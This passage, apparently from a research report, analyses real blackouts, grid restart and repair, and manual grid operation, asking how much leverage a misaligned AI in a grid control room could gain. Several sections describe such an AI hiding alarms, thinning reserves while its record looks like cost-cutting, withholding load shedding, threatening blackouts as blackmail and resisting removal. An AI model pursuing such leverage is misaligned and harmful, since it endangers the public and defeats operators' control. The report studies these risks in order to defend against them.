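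FirstEnergy had also missed an earlier chance at 13:31, when a 597-megawatt generating unit near Cleveland shut down and the company's operators did not check which further losses the grid could survive. Later simulations by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force showed that, with the unit running, the grid would still have met the N-1 rule's emergency limits after losing its first big line that afternoon.

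Between 15:05 and 15:41, three 345-kilovolt lines failed after touching trees that FirstEnergy had not trimmed. None was carrying more than its emergency rating. The power moved to smaller lines, which overloaded and began to fail. At 16:05:57 another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis-Star, disconnected because its relay responded to heavy flow and low voltage as if to a distant short circuit. The investigators concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand in the Cleveland-Akron area, about 22 per cent of the area's load, before Sammis-Star disconnected could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for doing this, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

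The grid stabilised after each of the next few failures, but more lines and power stations disconnected in Ohio and Michigan. Just after 16:10:38, the last large line from northern Ohio to the east failed. Power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit had to go around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped to 3,700 megawatts, and little more than a second later 2,100 megawatts was flowing the other way. By 16:13 the blackout had cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand. Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

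Relays both spread this blackout and stopped it. After Sammis-Star, back-up relays set to detect distant faults disconnected another thirteen important lines. If those lines had stayed in service, each might have run hot for 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into an object, which might have given operators time to recognise the problem and shed load. But at 16:10:45 other relays cut the last major connections between the north-east and the rest of the Eastern Interconnection. Nobody ordered this separation, and the areas to the south and west mostly kept their power.

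Load shedding inside the separated area had mixed results. Relays disconnected 10,648 megawatts of demand in New York and 7,800 in Ontario, but much of both still lost power, partly because many generators had already shut down and power was swinging violently across the region. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces kept power as an electrical island, as did about half of western New York.

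The failed alarms are probably the closest precedent for a misaligned AI in a control room. FirstEnergy's operators didn't hear about events that should have made them act, though no program opened a breaker or sent a false command. An AI that chose which alarms to show could have the same effect. Neighbouring companies had accurate data, noticed that something was wrong and telephoned FirstEnergy. Their calls were an independent check that might have worked if the operators had believed them. If every control room relied on the same AI to interpret its data, the neighbouring companies might not notice the problem either.

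### Texas, February 2021

The Texas emergency developed slowly enough for people to intervene. During a severe winter storm, generating plants broke down, lost part of their output or could not start. For more than two days an average of 34,000 megawatts was unavailable, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central* (2021). That was nearly half of the state's record winter demand. The Texas interconnection has only small links to its neighbours, so the state could import very little power.

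The worst moment came shortly before 2 a.m. on 15 February, when the frequency fell to about 59.3 hertz. It stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. ERCOT later said that generators could have started disconnecting after nine minutes at that level, which would have threatened a total blackout. Its operators ordered local utilities to cut off customers in successive blocks, and the frequency recovered.

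ERCOT eventually ordered 20,000 megawatts of cuts. American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures, recommendations to prevent Winter Storm Uri* (2021) quotes the federal report as saying that more than 4.5 million people lost power and that this was the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history. FERC and NERC give a larger total for the cuts, 23,418 megawatts, which includes neighbouring regions.

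The control room mainly decided when to start cutting power and how much to cut, and it could not make frozen power stations run. Plant owners had decided over many years how much to spend on protecting their equipment from cold, and FERC (2021) called for stronger rules on preparing for cold weather. The choice of which customers to cut also affected supply. Some cuts stopped gas facilities that supplied power stations, because nobody had registered the facilities as critical, and this reduced the amount of electricity available.

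Of the three events, this one best supports the idea that an AI could gain leverage by withholding service. For a few minutes, the grid depended on operators promptly giving an unpopular order to shed load. An AI with sole authority over load shedding could have withheld that order. Automatic relays remained as a last defence, and the frequency stopped falling just above the level at which they generally begin to act. If the operators had been late, the relays might have saved the grid, but with so much generation missing they might also have failed.

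### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

More than 50 million people lost power in the Iberian blackout, the first in Europe caused by rising voltage. The official investigation took just over ten months and involved 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of many factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control, rapid drops in output and generator disconnections.

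On that sunny spring day, wind and solar supplied about 70 per cent of Spain's generation. Spain's rules had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. That left ten conventional plants to provide continuous voltage control, according to Bialek, and few of them were in the south, where the trouble started. Some also provided less voltage control than they should have. UKERC notes that Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had already asked for a change to the rules on renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve it.

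A power station in Andalusia that was due to run on 28 April became unavailable the previous evening. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, but after security checks in the morning it concluded that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. That decision looks important in hindsight. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides from the expert panel, records it but does not say whether another station would have prevented the blackout.

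Just after noon, power flows and voltages across the peninsula began to swing about every 1.6 seconds. Bialek attributes this to faulty controls at a solar plant. At 12:19 a slower swing began between Iberia and eastern Europe. The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure for damping such swings, which included reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. This damped the swings but left Spain's lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The operators had also switched off some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

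Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) gives the sequence that followed, based on the 472-page final report:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages began to rise. Over the next minute, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and small ones by about 200. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it. |
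| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnected, a loss of 727 megawatts. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar disconnected in several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding began. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, stopped, and the whole system collapsed. |

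In the 2025 Iberian blackout, operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection, and another 27 seconds before the grid collapsed. Connecting more shunt reactors, which lower voltage, could have helped. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. But operators had to decide to connect each remaining reactor and then do it by hand, and they did not have enough time.

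Protection settings made matters worse. Some plants disconnected at voltages the rules required them to withstand, and some did so without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. When the transformer near Granada disconnected, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal European range of 380 to 420. Rooftop solar panels were also shutting off automatically, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

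Load shedding then worked as designed but did not help. Its relays respond to low frequency, which by this stage was a result of the overvoltage. Many of the customers they cut off had been absorbing reactive power, and losing them also reduced the load on the lines, so Bialek concludes that shedding raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. Red Eléctrica (2025) likewise said that its defence systems had activated correctly but could not isolate an incident of this kind. According to the panel's simulations, more rotating mass would not have prevented the collapse either, although more reactive power in reserve could have.

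The Iberian blackout cut off all demand on the mainland systems of Spain and Portugal, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. The rest of Europe was barely affected, apart from a brief disturbance in south-western France. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* says protective devices kept the loss of synchronism from spreading further into the continent.

The expert panel did not assign legal blame. In April 2026 Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies over less serious ones. When the panel published its first findings in 2025, the chair of ENTSO-E's board said nothing in them pointed to a cyberattack, as The Sun (Malaysia) (2025) reported.

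### How much an AI in the control room could decide

These investigations support one part of the case for worrying about a grid AI, which is that whoever sets the operating state can make a cascade much more likely without doing anything that looks hostile. In Spain, declining to replace a power station and following the standard procedure for oscillations were both defensible decisions. A misaligned AI could keep reserves slightly too thin for months, and its record might look like that of a manager trying to save money. Even after a blackout, investigators might need most of a year to establish which decisions had contributed to it.

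However, thin reserves only make a blackout more likely. FirstEnergy's grid failed only when a hot afternoon coincided with overgrown trees and several other mistakes. An AI waiting for a similar coincidence might wait a long time, and a competent neighbouring grid operator or regulator could notice the missing reserves first.

The AI would also have trouble predicting how far a blackout would spread. To reproduce the 2003 cascade, engineers had to calculate the state of the grid 240 times for each second of the event, and they warned that it might never be possible to prove completely what happened in the last stages. Investigators of the 2025 blackout struggled to get good data from several plant owners and local network companies. An AI running one control room would not normally have that data either, or know how every relay outside its area was set. It could threaten a blackout, but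 could hardly promise that the blackout would stop at a chosen city or spare the data centre the AI ran on. This uncertainty makes the threat less useful for blackmail and makes it harder for the AI to cut off most customers while keeping power for itself. Better data and more capable AI could reduce the uncertainty, though faults in other companies' equipment would still be hard to foresee.

Relays and load shedding limit the damage automatically, without action from the control room. In 2003 and 2025 they kept the blackouts from spreading to most of the surrounding grid. They are less reliable at protecting the region where the failure starts, and sometimes they make things worse there. These blackouts were also accidents, and the same protections might do worse against an AI that had studied their settings. On this evidence, an AI with control of one region's grid could plausibly cause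 a regional blackout, but would find it much harder to black out a continent. Most of the equipment would probably survive, because relays are mainly designed to protect it.

That protection depends on keeping the local devices independent. Bialek points out that inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, are replacing spinning machines, so software now does work that physics used to do. The panel's remedies include switching reactors automatically and having solar plants respond to voltage. Both are sensible, since people were too slow in 2025. A reactor switched by a simple local relay would keep working whatever an AI in the control room did. If the EMS switched the reactor instead, the grid would still respond faster, but an AI in charge of the EMS would control one more piece of equipment.

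## How long restart and repair take

After a collapse, the grid is usually mostly intact, but operators have no electricity to restart it with. In the best-known cases, they have restored most of the supply within hours or a few days. Replacing a large transformer that has burnt out can take more than two years. The case for worrying about an AI in the control room depends heavily on these long replacement times, although most blackouts end within hours or days.

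### How a black start works

A large power station needs electricity to start. Its pumps, fans and controls normally draw power from the grid, which has none to supply after a total blackout. A black start therefore begins at a few stations that can start without grid power, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with a battery or diesel engine to start them. FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) calls the route from one of these stations to the next power station a cranking path.

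Before sending power along that path, operators find out what still works and agree on a strategy with their reliability coordinator. They also open circuit breakers so that the first line they switch on doesn't feed a whole city at once. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a draft plan for Great Britain, allows two and a half hours between confirming a blackout and restoring power to the first customers.

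Every line on the path is lightly loaded at this stage, and this can push the voltage too high. Lightly loaded lines also raised the voltage in Spain in 2025. The self-starting unit has to absorb the excess reactive power until customers are connected to the line. Once power reaches a larger station, that station can run its own pumps and start.

Operators then reconnect customers in small blocks, because a small island has little rotating mass. Suppose a 100-megawatt unit with an inertia constant of 4 seconds picks up a 10-megawatt block on a 50-hertz grid. By the formula given earlier, the frequency starts to fall at (10 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 100), or about 0.6 hertz per second. On a 25-gigawatt grid with an inertia constant of 3 seconds, the same block would make it fall at only about 0.003 hertz per second. The size of a block is also hard to predict, because after hours without power, fridges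 and heaters switch on together, while some factories stay shut.

One generator in each island runs in isochronous mode, adjusting its output to hold the frequency constant, while the others share the load. Power stations don't usually run this way. One Texas transmission company told FERC that some plants it had worked with were unfamiliar with the mode, and that nobody had a verified list of the units capable of it.

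As more stations start, the island grows and can take larger blocks of load. Crews then join it to a neighbouring island at a substation chosen in advance, after matching the two islands' frequency and voltage. Joining them makes both more stable, but a fault can then bring down a larger area.

In its modelling, NESO assumes that 12 local restoration plans can run at once, and that after the first block each one reconnects another every 10 minutes. In 24 hours, each plan could reconnect 130 blocks, for a total of 1,560. Restoring 24,000 megawatts in that time would require an average block of about 15 megawatts. With 20 minutes between blocks, the average block would have to be twice as large, which would be harder for a newly formed island to absorb. The arithmetic is crude because islands merge and blocks grow, but it shows why the speed of routine switching matters so much. NESO estimates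 that a 10-minute interval everywhere would cut the time needed to restore 60 per cent of demand by about a third.

### What can stall a restart

The longer a restart is delayed, the longer it tends to take, mainly because substation batteries run down. These batteries power breakers, relays and communications when the grid is down. In a study of eight utilities, FERC (2017) found that they typically last at least eight hours. Crews can extend that by switching off nonessential equipment, and some utilities have permanent generators at the substations they would need first. Other substations may have lost power by the time a late restart begins, leaving operators unable to monitor or control them remotely.

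Fuel is a harder problem, because many self-starting units burn gas and parts of the gas network need electricity. FERC found that Texas had used simulations to check that it had enough black-start units, but the simulations assumed that gas would keep flowing throughout the blackout. Some of the units can also burn oil, and their owners keep enough on site for roughly three or four days at full output, after which the units depend on deliveries. One utility in the 2017 study pointed out that the pumps that fill the delivery trucks need power, and that the doors of the garages where the trucks are parked may need it too.

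A restart also requires many phone calls. NESO warns that mobiles and landlines may work only briefly after a national blackout. The eight American utilities had satellite phones and their own radio systems, but some worried that too many people would use the satellites at once. Most also expected traffic to delay their crews, and one had arranged for helicopters.

An island can also fail to pick up a block. NESO assumes that this happens one time in 20 and becomes less likely as a generator takes on more load. At a constant one in 20, there would be six or seven failures in a plan with 130 blocks, and any of them might shut the island down and make its operators start again. In NESO's model, cutting the rate to one in 100 would shorten the time to restore 60 per cent of demand by 24 per cent.

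NESO is more concerned about staffing than about most of these problems. It rates the risk of having too few staff at three out of five for likelihood and four out of five for impact, and blames high turnover and heavier workloads. Its remedies include recruitment, and keeping former control-room staff authorised to work. A grid operator that had handed routine decisions to an AI would probably have fewer such people to call on.

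### How long past restarts took

| Blackout | Time to restore supply | Help from live grids |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada, 2003 | 29 hours for New York City, up to four days in parts of the United States | Neighbouring grids and surviving islands |
| South Australia, 2016 | About eight hours for 80 to 90 per cent of the load that the damaged network could still serve, 13 days for the last of it | Victoria |
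| Spain, 2025 | About 16 hours for the transmission grid | France and Morocco |
| Portugal, 2025 | About 12 hours for the transmission grid | Spain, from the early evening |

The official investigation of the 2003 blackout said that some parts of the United States went without power for four days, but most people got it back much sooner. Knake's *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid* gives the most often repeated figure, that 50 million people lost power for four days, which is too pessimistic. Ontario had rotating power cuts for more than a week, partly because several of its nuclear reactors could not restart quickly.

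Restart and repair can overlap, as they did in South Australia. A storm had knocked down transmission towers, and the last customers to regain power had to wait for crews to put up temporary ones. Everyone else had to wait only for the restart. The state had paid two power stations to provide black-start service, but neither succeeded, according to the Australian Energy Market Operator's final report. Operators restarted the grid mostly with power from the neighbouring state of Victoria.

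All of these restarts drew power from a neighbouring grid that was still running, so none of them shows how long a restart takes without one. Texas has only small links to its neighbours, and Great Britain relies on undersea cables. If an entire interconnection went down, most of its operators would have no working grid beside them to draw on. Nobody has restarted the whole Eastern Interconnection or continental Europe without outside power, so any figure for how long it would take is a guess.

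### Black-start units in the cold

The Texas grid came close to a total blackout in February 2021, as ERCOT confirmed in answers to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021). Restarting it would have required black-start units to run in the same cold that was stopping other power stations. *Texas' "failsafe" generators failed, risking weeks-long catastrophe* (De Chant, 2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report that 9 of the 13 primary units and 6 of the 15 secondary units had outages during the freeze.

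Those numbers count units that had any outage over several days, so they do not mean that 15 of 28 would have failed to start when called. The Austin American-Statesman's *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid* reports, for example, that Austin's city utility said its primary unit ran throughout and its backup had only brief outages. Even so, De Chant's suggestion that the blackout could have lasted weeks or even months is hard to dismiss, because several units might have been down when the grid needed them.

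In the east, more than 150 black-start units with a combined capacity of about 19,000 megawatts also had outages during a storm in December 2022, according to NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025). About three-quarters of them burned gas. NERC recommended checking the units before each winter, testing them on their backup fuel, and making sure that plants could obtain waivers from pollution limits during a blackout.

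These storms cast some doubt on the British model, which gives each generating set a 2 per cent chance of failure. At that rate, the expected loss among the 28 units in Texas would have been about half a unit. Britain's winters are milder, and the two figures measure different things. But extreme weather can disable many units at once, and a model that treats failures as rare and independent will underestimate this risk. The same weather also makes a blackout more likely.

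### What North America and Great Britain require

North American rules require each transmission operator to have a plan for restarting the grid but set no time limit for carrying it out. Under standard EOP-005-3, the plan must identify the operator's black-start units, the cranking paths and the order in which other units will start. It must also set voltage and frequency limits, provide for off-site power, and cover reconnection to neighbouring grids and the return of control to the balancing authority. FERC noted that the standard does not fully account for how gas and electricity depend on each other. It urged the two industries to write a joint plan, but its recommendations are voluntary.

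From 31 December 2026, NESO must be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in each of seven regions of Great Britain within 24 hours, and all of it within five days. NESO judges its readiness from models, exercises and tests of individual power stations.

Preparations look broadly on track. In September, the energy regulator, Ofgem, judged that NESO had done what was needed for the industry to meet the standard, although some of the work could have gone faster (*End-scheme assessment of NESO's BP3 performance*, 2026, covering the year to March). By the end of 2025, the owners of 60 of the 72 gigawatts of generation under the relevant agreements had confirmed that their plants would by the deadline be able to withstand 72 hours without outside power. NESO said this was enough to meet the targets.

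Some of the supporting rules will not be ready by the December deadline. NESO's *GC0186* (2026), a consultation on changes to the grid's technical code, proposes regional restoration plans and firmer duties on network companies to switch quickly. The final version will not reach Ofgem until May 2027, but NESO says the changes are not essential for meeting the deadline.

One proposed change would let the transmission owner in England and Wales switch circuits back into service during a restart without waiting for NESO's instructions, as it often has to now. Scotland's two transmission owners already have a good deal of freedom to act by themselves. NESO wants the change because it would speed up a restart. It would also make a restart less dependent on one control room and the software running there.

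### Restarting without the control software

An AI that ran a control room would hold much of what operators use in a restart, including live measurements, network models and the software that sends commands. In its 2017 study, FERC asked the eight utilities about a situation close to losing these tools, in which SCADA or the EMS failed during a blackout. All eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans, but more slowly and with many more people in the field.

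Operators would send crews to substations to read voltages and work the switches, and instruct them by phone or radio. Power station staff would monitor and control the frequency locally. In the control room, some operators would track the state of the network with coloured pins on paper diagrams and each island's reserves in a spreadsheet. Engineers would test the next steps on power-flow software that runs separately from the energy management system (EMS).

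The software matters least at the beginning of a restart, because the EMS has nothing to estimate while the grid is dead and the first steps follow a route that engineers have already studied. It matters more later, when operators have to coordinate many islands and thousands of customers. Some of the utilities said that if they were unsure whether they had dealt with a cyber problem, they might keep the islands separate for longer so that a second failure would black out a smaller area. People who had just removed an AI they distrusted could do the same.

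This evidence is encouraging but not very strong, because the utilities were assessing themselves, FERC had picked ones with a reputation for competence, and some had prepared for the loss of SCADA much more than others. They expected a full restart after a widespread blackout to take more than a day even with their software, and did not estimate how much longer it would take without it. The British plan's model assumes easier conditions, in which SCADA keeps working for at least 72 hours.

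NESO is also adding software, the Restoration Decision Support Tool, which will combine live data, forecasts and the written plans, then recommend routes for restoring the network. NESO planned to put the first version into the control room in 2026 and expects to use it more as the number of plans grows. In its list of risks, NESO rated a delay to the tool as likely, at four out of five, but gave it the lowest possible score for impact because engineers would do the work by hand. A higher impact score in a later edition would be an early sign that the control room has come to depend on the tool.

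Keeping copies of the plans elsewhere is cheap. Some of the American utilities leave printed instructions at substations, and one has its crews carry them in their vehicles. An AI could still do harm by putting mistakes into the plans beforehand, especially if the same AI ran the studies meant to check them. Field tests offer some protection. By January 2026, NESO had completed 13 assessments of its black-start contractors, and in one the contractor energised a series of real lines and transformers.

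### Why large transformers take years to replace

Recovery can take years if broken equipment has to be replaced. In *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), the International Energy Agency reported that buyers were waiting up to four years for large power transformers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that the average wait in the United States in mid-2025 was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. Estimates of the wait for high-voltage circuit breakers vary more, from under two years to more than three.

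Gas turbines are at least as slow to arrive. In 2025 the main manufacturers were offering delivery dates around 2029 or later for many large new orders, and some buyers reported waits of up to seven years. Demand has stayed strong, partly because of data-centre developers. New factories should eventually shorten the wait for transformers, but Siemens Energy and Hitachi Energy did not plan to start making large ones at their new American plants until 2027 and 2028.

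These waits partly reflect full order books. A factory can build a transformer in much less time than a new customer waits for one. In a national emergency, a government could move damaged substations to the front of the queue, so the average wait in normal times probably overstates how long the most urgent repairs would take. This priority would help much less if a hundred transformers needed replacing instead of a few.

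Large transformers are hard to swap because utilities order most of them for a particular site. A replacement has to match the original's voltages on both sides, its impedance and its connections, and it has to fit the space available. The largest weigh up to about 400 tons and travel on special railway wagons, of which North America has only a few dozen. Few factories can make large transformers, and the United States imports about four-fifths of those it buys.

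Utilities keep spare transformers and have several schemes for sharing them. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners tested a set of smaller transformers that could do the job of one large unit. They moved the set from St Louis to Houston and had it running in less than a week. One of the main sharing schemes, the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, legally requires members to sell their spares to each other only after a terrorist attack for which the president declares an emergency. Damage caused by a utility's own AI might not qualify, though members could still agree to help.

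Supply can also return before a damaged transformer is repaired or replaced. A transformer fire at the North Hyde substation in west London closed Heathrow airport for most of a day in March 2025. Engineers restored supply through other equipment within about a day, long before they could have replaced the burnt transformer. In 2013, damage at the Metcalf substation in California put 17 transformers out of service at once. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. It had the substation working again in 27 days because the transformers could be repaired in place.

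### The August 2026 emergency order

On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign grid equipment. According to the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), the equipment might contain hidden means of remote access, and trade disruption could cut off its supply. The order covers transformers, breakers, turbines, inverters, relays, industrial controllers and safety instrumented systems, along with their software and maintenance services.

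The order prohibits a purchase or installation only if the energy secretary finds that the supplier has ties to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and that the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, counts 24 countries that the order covers and notes that most are not typical suppliers to the power industry. The exceptions are Russia, which supplies enriched uranium, Ethiopia, which supplies solar cells, and China, which supplies many kinds of equipment. The order could lengthen the wait for some equipment by removing Chinese suppliers, but most of the foreign factories that make large transformers for the United States are outside China. Much depends on the detailed rules, which are due by 24 December.

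The order also applies to equipment that utilities have already installed. The energy secretary can require owners to isolate, disconnect or replace it, but must first consider the effect on reliability and whether secure replacements are available. The secretary may also let owners comply in stages. A regulator who wanted to remove a distrusted AI from the grid would face the same constraints if the AI were built into the equipment. The order covers only foreign-produced equipment, so it would not help with an AI from an American company.

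### Do long repairs make an AI hard to replace?

A long wait for transformers matters only if something has destroyed transformers, and a blackout does not normally do that because relays disconnect equipment before the fault can wreck it. Restoration times are good evidence that this works, since Spain could not have restored its transmission grid in 16 hours if the collapse had burnt out many of its transformers. In South Australia, the storm broke the towers before the blackout began, so the blackout did not cause that damage.

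Relay protection is imperfect, and it would be much weaker against an AI that could change the relays' settings as well as give orders from the control room. But even when equipment breaks, repairing it and removing the AI are separate jobs that different people can do at the same time. Let C be the time to take back control, S the time to restart and D the time to repair. Customers who do not depend on the broken equipment get their power back after about C + S. The rest wait for C + S or D, whichever is longer. In either case, the AI loses its role after C.

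If C is one day, S is two days and D is 900 days, the AI is removed on the first day, most customers have power on the third, and a few may wait two and a half years. Doubling the repair time would be terrible for the people waiting but would not delay the AI's removal. Because of the N-1 rule, long repairs would black out a whole region only if many sites were damaged.

Lead times add to leverage in two ways. They make the threats of sabotage discussed earlier more frightening, and they can also lengthen C where the AI is part of the hardware, as in the industrial devices CISA described. Unless the owner can switch the AI off and leave the device running by ordinary rules, removing the AI means buying new devices, and the owner can't take back control until they are delivered. This is a good reason to follow CISA's advice and insist on an off switch in the contract.

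### What an abrupt stop does to a plant

A power outage can do more lasting damage to some of the grid's customers than to the grid itself. An aluminium smelter passes a large current through cells of molten material, and this current also keeps the material at about 960°C. If the power fails for more than a few hours, the material begins to solidify. In December 2016, the Portland smelter in the Australian state of Victoria lost power for about five and a half hours. One of its two production lines froze, and output fell to roughly a quarter of capacity. Restoring the lost production took months and more than A$200 million in government support.

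Lead smelters and steelworks have similar problems. During the South Australian blackout, material hardened inside the blast furnace at Port Pirie and stopped lead production for about two weeks, although most of the state had power back the same night. The contents of a refinery are less likely to solidify completely, but after a sudden stop, heavy oil can set in the pipes, carbon can bake onto furnace tubes, and linings can crack as they cool. After the Texas freeze of 2021, several refineries needed weeks to return to normal.

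A safety instrumented system stops the plant from exploding or releasing something poisonous, but it doesn't prevent this kind of loss, and shutting the process down may itself ruin the furnace. The black-start procedure doesn't help much either. A large smelter can draw several hundred megawatts, far more than an early island can pick up in blocks of 15 megawatts, so it may have to wait well beyond the few hours its cells can last without power.

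A short blackout can cause damage at these plants that takes a long time to repair, so an AI that can only interrupt their power supply could still do lasting harm. An AI that runs such a plant has more leverage than one that runs most other plants, but only if people cannot take over before the metal sets. A planned shutdown avoids most of the harm, because staff can drain or cool the equipment in the proper order. The owner of a smelter therefore needs a crew that can take over from the AI within a few hours, at any time of day.

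## Running grids and plants by hand or in islands

An AI that people can remove in an hour has little leverage, even if replacement transformers take a long time to arrive. The strongest evidence against the argument that running the grid would give a misaligned AI leverage is that grid operators already plan for suddenly losing their tools, and some have kept the power on for months without them. But their staff still knew how to do the work by hand, so this evidence may not apply to a control room that has relied on AI for ten years.

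### How far back people would have to go

Running a grid "by hand" can mean anything from switching off one program to sending crews to every substation. How much people would have to do by hand after removing an AI depends on what the AI was able to alter.

| What people stop using | How they run the grid instead | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | Ordinary EMS and SCADA software, with operators deciding | Daily practice in most control rooms |
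| The main control room | A backup control centre | Yearly tests of at least two hours |
| The EMS, briefly | Phone calls and whatever readings remain | Dozens of outages a year in North America |
| Remote control of substations | Crews who read meters and work switches on site | More than two months at Ukrainian distribution companies |
| Links to neighbouring grids | An island that balances itself | Nearly three weeks in Ukraine and Moldova |

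Removing an AI that only forecasts and advises would put operators in the situation described in the first row, where they lose some accuracy but work much as before. If the AI could change the EMS, or had drafted relay settings, nobody would know at first which parts of the software to trust. Operators might then also have to work without the EMS until somebody had checked it or installed a clean copy.

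### When control-room software fails

Control-room software fails fairly often. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports 42 significant failures of energy management systems in 2024, 27 of which were a complete loss of monitoring or control. None cut off customers or caused the loss of a generator or transmission line. From 2020 to 2024 the average outage lasted 77 minutes, and the software was available 99.992 per cent of the time, or all but about 42 minutes a year. Many of the causes were mundane. At one company, staff replaced a failed clock, set up the new one incorrectly and lost all monitoring and control.

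A grid does not need constant instructions to keep the lights on. According to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an analysis from the cybersecurity training organisation SANS, a distribution system keeps delivering power without SCADA unless something changes its state, for example by opening a breaker. NERC's count of outages supports the earlier point that an AI that stopped working would do little immediate harm.

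These outages are less informative about what would happen over a whole day, when demand can rise and fall by thousands of megawatts. They also rarely coincide with serious trouble on the grid. An exception was in 2003, when FirstEnergy's alarms failed and the company lost three large lines in the less than two hours before the cascade began.

NERC's mandatory standard *Loss of Control Center Functionality* also requires North American operators to have a backup for the control room. They must be able to bring it fully into use within two hours, and neither centre may depend on the other. Every year they must time the changeover and run the backup for at least two hours. Reliability coordinators need a second facility with certified staff, while balancing authorities and transmission operators can buy the service from a contractor.

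This is a good defence against a fire or flood but a weaker one against bad software. The standard also requires operators to keep the backup consistent with the main centre, and the easiest way to do that is to run the same programs in both. If an AI is part of the EMS, the yearly test may show only that the AI works at both centres. The standard doesn't require a third option in case both fail. A utility could make the test much more useful by keeping a version of the EMS without AI at the backup centre and running the grid from there for longer than two hours.

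### Several days without an EMS

NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System and Supervisory Control* (2017), from an association of North American transmission companies, considers a much worse case, in which utilities across several regions lose both their main and backup control systems for days. The paper compares running a grid this way to driving on a spare tyre, since it is possible but less efficient, less reliable and hard to sustain.

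NATF had utilities rank 11 capabilities they would need. Voice communication took the first two places, followed by the area control error calculation and frequency readings. At least half of the utilities that answered had more than two ways of providing these. Load and wind forecasting came last. Since forecasting is now one of the main uses of machine learning in grid operation, this suggests operators could do without today's AI fairly easily in an emergency. Forecasting would probably rank higher now than in 2017, because there is more wind and solar power to predict.

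Balancing without an EMS is easier than it sounds. An area's control error can be calculated from just its frequency and the flows on its lines to neighbours, and some of the utilities in FERC's 2017 study had a separate backup program that did this with data from other communication links. A dispatcher could phone corrections to power stations every few minutes. The frequency would vary more than usual, and governors would have to correct more of the imbalance.

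Staffing is harder. Most of the utilities FERC reviewed expected field staff to work 12-hour shifts, or 16 hours at most. Keeping one person at each of 100 substations around the clock would take 200 people working 12-hour shifts with no days off. At a more sustainable 42 hours a week, it would take 400, because a week has 168 hours. If people had to work in pairs, it would take 800. One utility planned to save staff by stationing skilled crews at a few base substations and having them inspect others on set routes. Some utilities would also send line-maintenance and construction workers to read the meters.

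Given these numbers, a utility could work this way much more easily for a week than for a year. Few substations have enough food, water or toilets for a long stay. NATF also points out that the people reading meters would be the same ones who repair ordinary faults, and that a utility could keep going longer if it had to do only selected tasks by hand.

Running a grid by hand or in islands also depends on operators being able to communicate. Every two years NERC runs GridEx, an exercise in which utilities and government agencies respond to a simulated attack on the grid. In 2021 participants found that strained communications could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*. Participation is growing, though. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that it rose by nearly 50 per cent in the latest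 exercise from 2023, when more than 250 organisations took part.

### Safe operation and normal service

A grid run safely by hand may still be unable to supply everyone. Without software to test the effect of each possible failure, operators would keep power flows further below the lines' limits and run more power stations close to customers.

Suppose a region can generate 7,500 megawatts and normally imports up to 3,000. If its operators cut the import limit to 2,000 as a precaution, they can supply 9,500 megawatts. On a mild day with demand of 8,000, no customers would lose power, though their electricity would probably cost more. On a very hot day with demand of 10,000, the operators would have to find savings in electricity use or cut off 5 per cent of demand. An AI would therefore have more leverage in a heatwave than in spring. A utility that doubts its AI should try running without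 it in mild weather, before it has to in bad weather.

### Ukraine after the 2015 attack

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies took their SCADA systems offline and sent engineers to operate the substations by hand. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says they restored power in six hours. SANS reports that one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations serving 80,000 customers from about 15:30 and had reconnected all of them by 18:56.

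More than two months after the attack, the companies were still running the substations manually and could not operate the breakers remotely. Some of the devices that linked the control rooms to the substations no longer worked. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks enough to go back to remote control.

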